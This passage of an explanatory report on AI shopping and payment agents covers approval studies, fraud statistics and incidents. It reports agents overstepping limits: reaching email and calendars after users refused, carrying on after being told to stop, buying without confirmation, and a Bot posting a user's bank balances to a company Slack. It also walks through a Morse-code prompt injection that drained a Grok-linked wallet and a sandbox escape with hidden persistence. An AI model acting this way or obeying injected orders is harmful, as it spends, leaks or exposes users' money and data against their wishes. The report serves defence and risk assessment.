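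Other figures suggest that users who approve nearly everything sometimes pay closer attention at other points. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, according to Anthropic. Many of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. In a separate Anthropic study of how habits change with experience, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt more when something looks unusual.

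If a company publishes an approval rate without testing users on planted bad requests, readers learn very little about safety, because only such a test can distinguish careful users from careless ones.

### Extras that sound reasonable

Fatigue is only one reason people approve things they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 Americans who work outside the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, a trip to the airport and the tidying up afterwards. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Two of these were purchases: $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

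One group approved or denied every action. A second group had an AI reviewer, which let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that the user had not requested. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Asked about everything | AI reviewer | User's own rules |
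|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approved the insurance when asked | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Approved the lounge pass when asked | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |

The second column is the most relevant to Grok Bot because Auto Review works in a similar way. The AI reviewer in Yan's study judged every unrequested action correctly, yet people then approved nearly half of them. Even if Auto Review made no mistakes, the user would still make the final decision and might approve insurance they hadn't requested because it sounds sensible.

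Some of these approvals may not have been errors. Most participants also let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would regret. A user who is offered insurance and decides to buy it has used the approval step properly. The cost comes from small extras that people wouldn't have looked for but accept because the assistant has already presented them.

The poor result for rules is harder to explain. Participants chose "ask" for 31 of the 35 rules about money, so most of the rules left the decision until a request arrived. People may have felt that they had already dealt with safety by writing a rule, and been less careful when the request came. That is a guess, and the comparison is weaker than the others because some people joined the third group after random assignment had ended. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an "Ask first" rule in Grok Bot as protection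 in itself, because the user still has to answer each question well.

People do worse when an attacker has compromised the agent itself. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 participants realistic jobs, such as choosing the best candidate from a pile of CVs, with a secretly compromised agent. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, and 2.7% correctly identified it, although three-quarters had felt confident that they could spot AI risks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. These participants too were often highly confident while missing the defects, partly because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed them.

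A shopper can miss a bad payment request by checking that the total is under $200 when the model number is wrong. A more useful habit is to decide before opening the request what would make the order wrong.

### Payments that people make to fraudsters themselves

Fraudsters were already getting people to approve bad payments long before AI agents could shop. The UK has unusually detailed figures because its banks count authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim sends the money, separately from theft by someone else. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) reports losses of £576.4 million across 248,070 cases in 2025, an average of about £2,300 per case. Losses were 19% higher than in 2024.

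The trend is less certain than that increase suggests. UK Finance notes that the consultancy Frontier Economics found that losses fell by £73 million after October 2024, when banks became liable for most such losses. Frontier Economics dated each scam by when the victim paid, while UK Finance's annual figures date it by when the bank closed the case. Romance and investment scams can take years to come to light, so some of the 2025 losses come from payments made in earlier years.

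Losses have also shifted away from what UK Finance calls malicious redirection, in which the victim means to pay someone genuine, such as a solicitor, but a criminal supplies different account details. These scams cost about £139 million in 2025, just under a quarter of the total, compared with more than half in 2020. The other £437 million went to malicious payees, where the money reaches the person the victim intended to pay, but that person is a criminal. Losses of this kind rose by 35% in a year.

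Fake sellers belong to the second group. Purchase scams cost a record £118.1 million in 2025, though individual losses are usually small. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025*, almost one in ten UK adults said they had fallen for a purchase scam, and 60% of recent victims of all types of authorised scam had lost less than £200.

These victims chose the seller and made the payment themselves. A user approving a Bot's purchase sees less than they did, because the Bot visits the shop and the user sees only a summary. Users asked to approve purchases probably won't catch fake shops more often than people shopping for themselves do.

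### What name checks and warnings changed

In 2020, the largest UK banks introduced Confirmation of Payee. When a customer sets up a new payment, the bank compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer of any mismatch before sending the money.

The Confirmation of Payee check has worked well against honest mistakes. Pay.UK, which runs the service, reports in *Confirmation of Payee the journey so far* that its measure of claims to recover misdirected payments has fallen by 53%.

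The effect on fraud is smaller. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) found "some evidence" that the check had curbed the growth of some scams. Using the regulator's data from the same year, the consumer group Which? put the reduction at 10% by value, relative to payment firms without the check. The regulator originally forecast that the check could help prevent about £150 million of losses a year.

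Which? blamed gaps in coverage, which criminals had exploited by moving their accounts to firms that didn't check names. The 10% figure may therefore overstate how well the check works, since a scam that moves from one bank to another improves the first bank's results and worsens the second's. The service now covers more than 99% of the organisations that send the UK's instant bank transfers. Redirection scams have since declined, which is consistent with name checks working, but banks also introduced other defences in those years.

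A name check can't do much about malicious payees. If a fake headphone shop opens an account in its own name, the name matches, whether the buyer is a person or a Bot. The check would help more if hidden text on a genuine supplier's page gave the Bot a thief's bank details.

Some people also ignore the warnings. In a YouGov survey of about 2,000 people for Lloyds Bank, 8% admitted to paying without further checks after a mismatch, according to Finextra's *Millions of Brits risking fraud by ignoring Confirmation of Payee warnings*. Fewer than half said they would look further if the check was unavailable. The true figures may be worse, because people tend to overstate how careful they are.

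Warnings from an AI agent can backfire. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because a product that warns its users seems honest. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and made the claim easy to verify. A warning such as "Check that the seller is genuine" is hard to act on, but users can quickly read that the shop's web address is three days old.

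### What the approval screen has to show

Even an attentive person can approve a bad payment if the screen misstates what it does. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in crypto from the exchange Bybit. Several people had to approve the transfer, but the thieves had tampered with the web page they used. The page showed a routine transfer while the approvers' devices signed an instruction that gave the thieves control of the wallet. Adding more approvers does little to prevent this kind of theft, because they all see the same false page.

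A signature or passkey proves that someone approved the payment, but not that the screen described it correctly. For that, the screen has to show the real payee, item and amount, taken from a source the agent can't alter. The approver may also need a second device that independently decodes the transaction and displays it in plain language.

For an ordinary purchase, no single company holds all of this information. The payment company has the amount and can identify the merchant. Only the shop's own system has a definitive record of what is in the basket and where it will be sent. The agent has its own record of what it is buying, and a Link request mostly displays that.

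The last step can also look harmless when an earlier one was not. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, and nothing in that request looks wrong. If the Bot changed a delivery address before sending a Link request, the change would be just as hard to notice.

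Hossain and colleagues tested what would help people catch bad payment requests. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
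| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps joined into one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The facts on the last two screens came from software that recorded the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it may have reduced bad approvals further, but the statistical range for that difference runs from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to four points more. Neither of the two fullest screens worked well when the problem passed through several intermediate files. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with each screen.

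Real users would probably catch fewer bad requests than the participants in the experiment did. Half of the requests in the experiment were bad, which gave participants a reason to stay suspicious, while a Grok Bot user might approve a hundred good purchases before a bad one appears.

### Ways to catch more bad requests

Fewer requests should leave people with more attention for each one, but the evidence is mixed. In Yan's study, the group with an AI reviewer faced 10 requests instead of 18 and blocked no more of the unrequested actions. Anthropic's testers got much worse at catching bad requests, but over 50 or more requests. Going from 18 to 10 may be too small a change to matter, and a shopper who gets three requests a week may not suffer from fatigue at all. The group with the AI reviewer also saved little time, spending an average of 120 seconds on permissions instead of 142.

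Claude Code's users reject far more plans than individual steps, so a Bot could ask the user earlier, by showing a shortlist with prices and delivery dates before it fills a basket. The user would then be choosing between products, which people find more interesting than confirming a payment. Nobody seems to have tested whether users catch more bad purchases this way.

Asking for approval only above a set price can reduce a user's losses if they read the fewer requests more carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Bot proposes 90 purchases of $20 and 10 of $300 in a month, and 2% of each kind are bad. If the user has to review all 100 and becomes careless, catching only 20% of the bad ones, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.8 × $4,800, or about $77. If the Bot asks only about purchases over $100, and the user reads those ten requests more carefully, catching 60% of the bad ones, the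 expected loss is 0.02 × ($1,800 + 0.4 × $3,000), or $60.

The threshold raises the expected loss for a user who would have stayed alert without it. A user who catches 60% of the bad purchases while reviewing all 100 has an expected loss of $38. With these numbers, the threshold lowers the expected loss only if the user would otherwise catch less than 37.5% of the bad purchases.

As with PayBox's spending limits, a threshold needs a running total, or an attacker could split one large theft into many small ones. EU payment rules let banks skip the customer's identity check for online payments of up to €30, but require it again after five such payments in a row or a total of €100.

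If the shop sent the basket and delivery address directly to the approval screen, a misled agent couldn't disguise a gift card as a phone case. The signed record of items and prices in Google's Agent Payments Protocol is a step toward this. No published experiment seems to have tested merchant-supplied details, so the best evidence is indirect. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the most detailed screen cut approvals of bad requests by 31 percentage points compared with the simplest one, but added 17 seconds per decision.

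Whether the fuller screen is worthwhile depends on how often the agent makes bad requests. If 2% of requests are bad and each puts $200 at risk, the screen saves about $1.23 per request before any refunds, which is well worth 17 seconds. If only one request in 5,000 is bad, it saves about a cent. The fuller screen also led people to refuse about six more good requests in every hundred. Shops would have to adopt a common format for it, and a fake shop would supply false details.

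Delaying a large or irreversible payment gives the user time to look again and gives a bank or relative time to step in. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a UK law that came into force on 30 October 2024 lets payment firms hold an outgoing payment for longer when they suspect fraud. The evaluation describes this law as background and doesn't measure its effect. The public seems willing to wait, since 83% of UK adults in the Payment Systems Regulator's survey said they would accept slight delays in return for security. However, it is easier to agree with that in a survey than to accept a delay while concert tickets are selling out.

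The best evidence that interruptions can work comes from bank branches. Under the Banking Protocol, UK branch staff call the police if they think a customer is being defrauded. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came into a branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers were waiting outside in their van, and police stopped them and arrested them. UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025 through about 12,000 emergency calls.

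In those cases a trained person used the time to ask questions. A Bot that only waited a day and then paid would achieve much less, so a delay needs to come with a message to the user and an easy way to cancel. A delay can also cost the user money when prices move quickly, as in a crypto swap. A sensible compromise might be to delay only first payments to a new crypto address and unusually large purchases, and let routine purchases such as printer paper go through at once.

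## Incidents and usage figures from systems in use

The best-documented theft involving Grok happened in May 2026, three months before Grok Bot's launch. Since then, Grok Bot has disclosed one user's bank details to colleagues, and security researchers have reported a way to take over the computer it works on. As of early December, there seem to be no public reports of a wrong purchase or stolen card traced to Grok Bot.

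### The theft from a Grok-linked wallet

Bankr is a crypto service that lets users send tokens by writing an ordinary sentence, even in a public post on X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that Bankr's developer, who posts as 0xDeployer, said whoever controls the X account controls its wallet. By May, Grok's wallet held billions of DRB tokens.

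The attack began with the permissions of Grok's wallet, which held a Bankr club membership token that expanded what the wallet could transfer. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker identified the token in the wallet beforehand, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* describes the attacker sending it there. If the database is right, a stranger could expand the wallet's permissions by sending it a membership token.

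The attacker then posted a message in Morse code and got the Grok chatbot to translate it. Grok's public reply contained a plain-English payment order addressed to Bankr's trading bot. The trading bot treated the reply as a genuine order and sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker's address.

This was a prompt injection that passed through two AI systems. Grok translated a puzzle, which would normally be harmless. The trading bot then carried out a payment order written in ordinary language, as its makers had designed it to do. The theft was possible because Bankr treated text from one AI system as permission to spend.

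Nobody stole the wallet's private key. Splitting the key among several computers, as PayBox does, wouldn't have prevented the theft, because the order went through the normal procedure for signing a payment.

An older version of Bankr's agent would have ignored the order. According to 0xDeployer, it had a fixed rule to disregard replies from Grok, so that one language model couldn't pass instructions to another. The developers left that rule out when they rewrote the agent. Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok's account, and account owners can switch off payments triggered by replies on X. A safety test of the old version would have given users false confidence in the new one, and Grok Bot changes often enough to carry the same risk.

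### How much of the money came back

The published accounts differ on the size of the theft and on what happened afterwards. An AI system wrote the text of one of them, the OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*.

| Account | Value of the stolen tokens | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|
| CryptoSlate | $155,000 to $200,000 | 80% returned, according to Bankr's developer, with the other 20% still to be discussed |
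| AI Incident Database | About $200,000 | The recipient sold the tokens, and linked funds were "later returned or converted" |
| OECD | $150,000 to $200,000 in one place, $155,000 to $180,000 in another | Not stated |

The range of values isn't surprising for a token worth a tiny fraction of a cent. Three billion tokens are worth $150,000 at $0.00005 each and about $200,000 at $0.000067.

The accounts of the return can also be reconciled if the thief sold the DRB for another currency and then sent back most of the proceeds, which would explain why the database records both a return and a conversion. The 80% figure is the best one to use because it is the most specific and comes from someone close to the case. It leaves $30,000 to $40,000 unreturned. CryptoSlate also mentions reports that the attacker kept some DRB as an informal reward for finding the flaw, but the developer's statement left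 the final 20% unsettled.

The 80% recovery is a poor guide to what the next crypto victim can expect, because it depended on the person who had the money returning it. Neither Bankr nor the blockchain could reverse the transfer.

### What the theft means for later products

The theft took place on 4 May, before PayBox and Grok Bot launched, so it is not a Grok Bot incident and can't be a failure of Auto Review, Link's approval requests or PayBox's passkey step. But it shows that text written by the Grok chatbot can cause a payment if another program acts on it, even when the chatbot has no payment tool of its own.

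Bankr's bot also didn't ask a person to approve the transfer, so the case isn't evidence of how well people check payment requests. It is more relevant to settings in which an agent can pay without approval, such as PayBox's autonomous setting or a card saved in Vault. If PayBox had held every payment until the owner approved it with a passkey, Grok's reply alone couldn't have moved the tokens, though an inattentive owner might still have approved the request.

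CryptoSlate recommends that ordinary software, rather than the language model, enforce spending limits and a list of permitted recipients. A $500 daily limit would have cut the first day's loss from as much as $200,000 to $500. A recipient list would have blocked the payment unless it included the thief's address. For ordinary PayBox transfers, MoonPay documents spending limits but no recipient list.

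### Bank details in a company Slack

Shane Mac, a tech founder and investor, had given Grok Bot access to a personal bank account and to Slack, a workplace chat service. One Thursday, probably 1 October, the Bot posted Mac's bank balances in a company channel under his name (Tangermann, 2026, *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*).

The post, a "monthly financial audit", broke down Mac's spending on a home gym in a barn, including the drains for a septic tank, and listed card repayments. When Mac complained, the Bot replied "That's on me" and went to delete the message if it was still up. Like a crypto transfer, the disclosure couldn't be reversed, because deleting the message wouldn't make colleagues forget it.

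Ancell links the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of several agent mishaps, attributes it to a mix-up of chat names. Both could be true. The shared computer would explain how the same Bot could reach both bank data and the company's Slack, and the mix-up would explain why the data went to that channel.

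SpaceXSI doesn't seem to have published its own explanation. The Bot's apology can't replace one, because a language model can write a fluent admission of fault without having any record of what went wrong.

It is also unclear which connection supplied the bank data. Grok Bot's Finance integration had appeared days earlier, on 26 September, but Mac may have connected the account another way. Benzinga (2026) reports that when Musk encouraged an X user to connect a bank account in August, the user's partner strongly opposed the idea.

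Mac lost no money, but details like these can help a fraudster. Someone who knows that a person is paying for septic drains can send a convincing invoice from a made-up drainage contractor, and a Bot with access to the inbox might treat it as a real bill. A Bot that confuses two chats with similar names could also confuse two payees, and if it were sending crypto, the user would get the money back only if the wrong recipient chose to return it.

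Auto Review covers calls to connected apps, so it should have examined the post. Published accounts don't establish whether it was switched on, whether it misjudged the post or whether an earlier "Always allow" rule let the post through, and each possibility would need a different fix. In all three cases, a user can prevent such a post by not connecting a bank account and a workplace chat to the same set of Bots.

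### Which Grok products the Israeli researchers tested

On 23 November, the Israeli news site ynet reported on three studies by Israeli security companies. The article, *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים* (קאהאן, 2026), groups the findings under the name Grok, but they concern at least two products.

| Researchers | Product tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Profero | Grok Bot | One malicious command could give an attacker control of the Bot's computer |
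| Claroc | Grok Build, which makes apps from written descriptions | 35,578 of 37,571 active apps were open to anyone |
| A third company | Unclear | Agents tried to reach email and calendars after users had refused |

Profero's study is the only one of the three that clearly relates to Grok Bot's payments. Omri Segev Moyal of Profero found that a single injected command could escape the Bot's isolated workspace and gain administrator rights over the server. Walla's *סכנה* (2026), another Hebrew report, counts eight weaknesses. These findings describe what an attacker could do, not reported customer losses.

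An attacker with that control could copy the browser's cookies, which the Bot's computer kept in a plain text file. Cookies are small pieces of data that keep a browser signed in to a website. With a shop's cookie, the attacker may be able to enter the user's account without a password and order goods with a card stored there. Keeping the card out of Vault wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker wouldn't need the card number.

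Link offers better protection here because its access token isn't on the Bot's computer, and the user would still have to approve any spend request an attacker created through the Bot. The connected email account is a greater concern because shops send order confirmations and one-time codes there. A thief who controlled the inbox could delete the message that would have alerted the user.

Profero also described how an attacker could keep permanent access that didn't appear in the system's logs and continued after access keys were changed. If an attacker did this, disconnecting an app or changing a key after a theft might not remove them.

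The company says it reported the problem on 24 August, four days before Grok Bot users could start buying through Link. According to קאהאן, the weakness was still open more than 75 days and 240 software updates later. SpaceXSI was releasing over three updates a day, so it could change the product quickly. The delay suggests that this fix was difficult or had low priority.

The meaning of "the server" in the article is unclear, but the cookies and connected accounts in Profero's example belong to one user. If the attacker controlled only that user's virtual machine, other customers should be safe.

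Claroc's study covers a different product, Grok Build. Asaf Aprozper and colleagues scanned the web addresses of apps that people had made with it. Any visitor could open nearly 95% of the active apps without a password. By default, anyone with the link could open an app, and public internet records made the addresses easy to find. Claroc estimated that about a tenth of the open apps held internal business or personal information, and that 650 to 800 held highly sensitive material. One contained a list of more than 3,500 hospital employees.

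*A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) apparently describes the same problem and reports that it affected thousands of users and SpaceXSI itself. The problem is a reason to be cautious about the default settings in Grok products. However, the 95% figure can't be used to estimate how often Grok Bot makes bad payments, because an app being visible to strangers has little in common with a shopping agent paying the wrong person. The exposure would matter to someone who used Grok Build to make a household budget and entered account details.

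The claim about agents that ignored a refusal needs the most care. Only if it concerns Grok Bot, rather than another Grok product, does it raise the question of whether a user's "Deny" reliably stops a purchase. The description resembles NewCore's test of Grok Bot, in which the Bot used connected apps in the background and carried on after the researcher told it to stop. The two may be the same study, but that is a guess. Even if they are, reading a calendar after a refusal is different from completing a payment. Link would still withhold the card after a refusal, but a card in Vault would have no such outside check.

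### Fake trading agents that steal wallet passwords

Some criminals use the popularity of AI agents to get people to install malicious software, rather than attacking the agents themselves. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such campaign, which the computer company HP detected between April and June 2026, before Grok Bot's launch.

The criminals built a website for a bot that supposedly traded crypto around the clock and whose name resembled that of a well-known AI assistant. The download contained a genuine program signed by Microsoft, which Windows trusted. When the victim opened the program, it loaded a malicious file that the criminals had placed beside it.

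That file looked for seven browser wallets, including MetaMask, Coinbase Wallet and Phantom. It closed the browser and replaced the wallet with a copy that looked the same. The victim then typed the wallet password into the copy, which sent it to the criminals and gave them control of the funds.

None of the payment controls in Grok's products would have stopped this theft, because it didn't involve a payment request. PayBox's split keys could protect money in a wallet created in PayBox. But if someone had imported a MetaMask wallet into PayBox and left MetaMask in the browser, the malware could still reach that wallet's key.

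HP advises people to keep wallet passwords and payment tasks out of agent apps they can't verify. For Grok Bot, the simplest precaution is to download it through the link on its maker's website. The fake trading agent targeted people who find such software through search results and advertisements, where an imitation of a popular new product would be easy to place.

Pogorelec also reports emails that asked people to use their phones to scan a QR code, which led to a fake Microsoft login page. Phones often have fewer defences than work computers. This matters for shopping agents because Link users approve purchases on their phones and may come to expect payment messages there. Opening the Link app directly is safer than following a link or code in a message. Passkeys also help, because a passkey made for the real site won't work on a fake one.

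### How much agents buy and trade

A detailed case report can prove that a failure is possible and explain how it happened. Bankr's missing rule is a good example, because other developers can check whether their own agents lack the same rule. But calculating how often the failure happens requires counts of failures and payments from the same product over the same period, which a case report doesn't provide.

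The published usage figures don't include the number of payments. Stripe has announced 38-fold monthly growth in purchases that agents make through Link, but not the starting number. Growth of that size could mean a rise from 100 purchases to 3,800, or from 100,000 to 3.8 million. If one purchase in 1,000 were bad, the higher totals would include about four bad purchases in the first case and 3,800 in the second. The growth figure also covers every agent that uses Link, so Grok Bot's share is unknown.

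If purchases did multiply by 38, most of them were recent, and many of the people approving them were probably new to the task. Users' habits may change as the requests become routine, so a low number of complaints in the first weeks could be misleading about safety.

The Coinbase figures are more detailed but still have no base. On 25 September, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, called Grok "the leading client for agentic traders on Coinbase currently". Daodu gives the shares of AI agent trading from 14 to 21 September:

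| Source of the trades | Share |
|---|---|
| Grok | About 60% |
| Customers' own command-line tools | About 22% |
| Claude | 13% |
| Perplexity | 3.5% |
| ChatGPT | 1.5% |

Coinbase doesn't seem to have published the data behind these percentages, and the chart's label, "Where agentic traders come from", doesn't make clear whether they measure dollars, orders or customers. Much of Grok's lead could come from a few people trading large sums if the percentages measure dollars, or from one program that trades every minute if they measure orders.

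The figures cover only crypto and derivatives, because Coinbase didn't extend the service to US stocks until the week of 22 September, just after the period measured. They also predate the order limits that Coinbase introduced in November. Daodu explains that the agents placed these trades without a person approving each one. The 60% share is therefore evidence that Grok users were willing to let it trade, but it doesn't show whether the trades were any good.

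Coinbase hasn't disclosed which coins the agents buy, so it is unclear how much of their trading is in obscure tokens, whose prices a thief can manipulate more easily.

Daodu reports 160 million automated payments to websites through x402, over 90% of them on one network, Base. These would total $1.6 million at a cent each, or $800 million at $5 each. Many automated payments may have nothing to do with shopping. An earlier CryptoSlate headline put crypto's "agent economy" at $28 trillion but attributed 76% of it to bots shuffling stablecoins.

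Public attention is an even weaker measure of use. 24/7 Wall St. noted that Musk's post about the Finance integration had 346,871 views but only 774 likes within hours. Neither number measures how many people connected a bank account.

### Reported wrong purchases and stolen cards

InternetUA's October summary describes the closest thing to a documented wrong purchase. A shopper who had returned a swimsuit asked an AI agent to find a replacement. The agent ordered one with money from the refund, skipping the usual confirmation step. The summary doesn't name the agent, so the case can't be attributed to Grok Bot.

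It is still a useful warning for Grok Bot's users. If the refund was store credit in the shopper's account, the agent didn't need a card, so Link wouldn't have received a request and removing a card from Vault would have made no difference. An "Ask first" rule for orders could have helped, as could ending the request with "Don't buy anything". The same summary mentions mistaken restaurant bookings and muddled guest lists for children's parties, which cost less but also come from an agent acting on a detail it got wrong.

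Musk said on 15 October that the Bot had never botched a purchase or leaked a card, and no public case up to early December clearly contradicts this.

On the same day, *Brain Genius Elon Musk Posts Private Info To X App* (Marquis, 2026) reported that Musk had posted his own email address and the last four digits of a credit card to his 241.7 million followers. The Bot didn't leak these details. Four digits aren't enough to buy anything, but they could help a fraudster pose as the cardholder's bank over the phone.

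Musk may have been right, but he had little basis for being sure. Profero had told the company about the weakness in Grok Bot seven weeks earlier, and the company still had not fixed it. An intruder who used the hidden access that Profero described would have left no trace in the system's logs. Card thefts are also hard for users to trace. A user who finds a strange charge may have given the same card number to 30 shops, and the bank will usually replace the card without finding out which shop lost the number.

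Wrong purchases are easier to notice but seldom make the news. Someone who receives the wrong charger will probably send it back and forget about it. As an invented example, suppose Grok Bot has made a million purchases, 0.5% of them were wrong, and one in 10,000 wrong purchases leads to a public report naming the Bot. The 5,000 wrong purchases would lead to an average of 0.5 public reports, and the chance of no report at all would be e^(−0.5), or about 61%.

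With 10 million purchases and the same rates, the chance of no report would fall to e^(−5), or 0.7%, and the lack of reports would be much stronger evidence that errors are rare. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is more accurate. SpaceXSI and Stripe could settle this by publishing the number of Grok Bot purchases in a given month and the refunds, disputes and fraud claims that followed.
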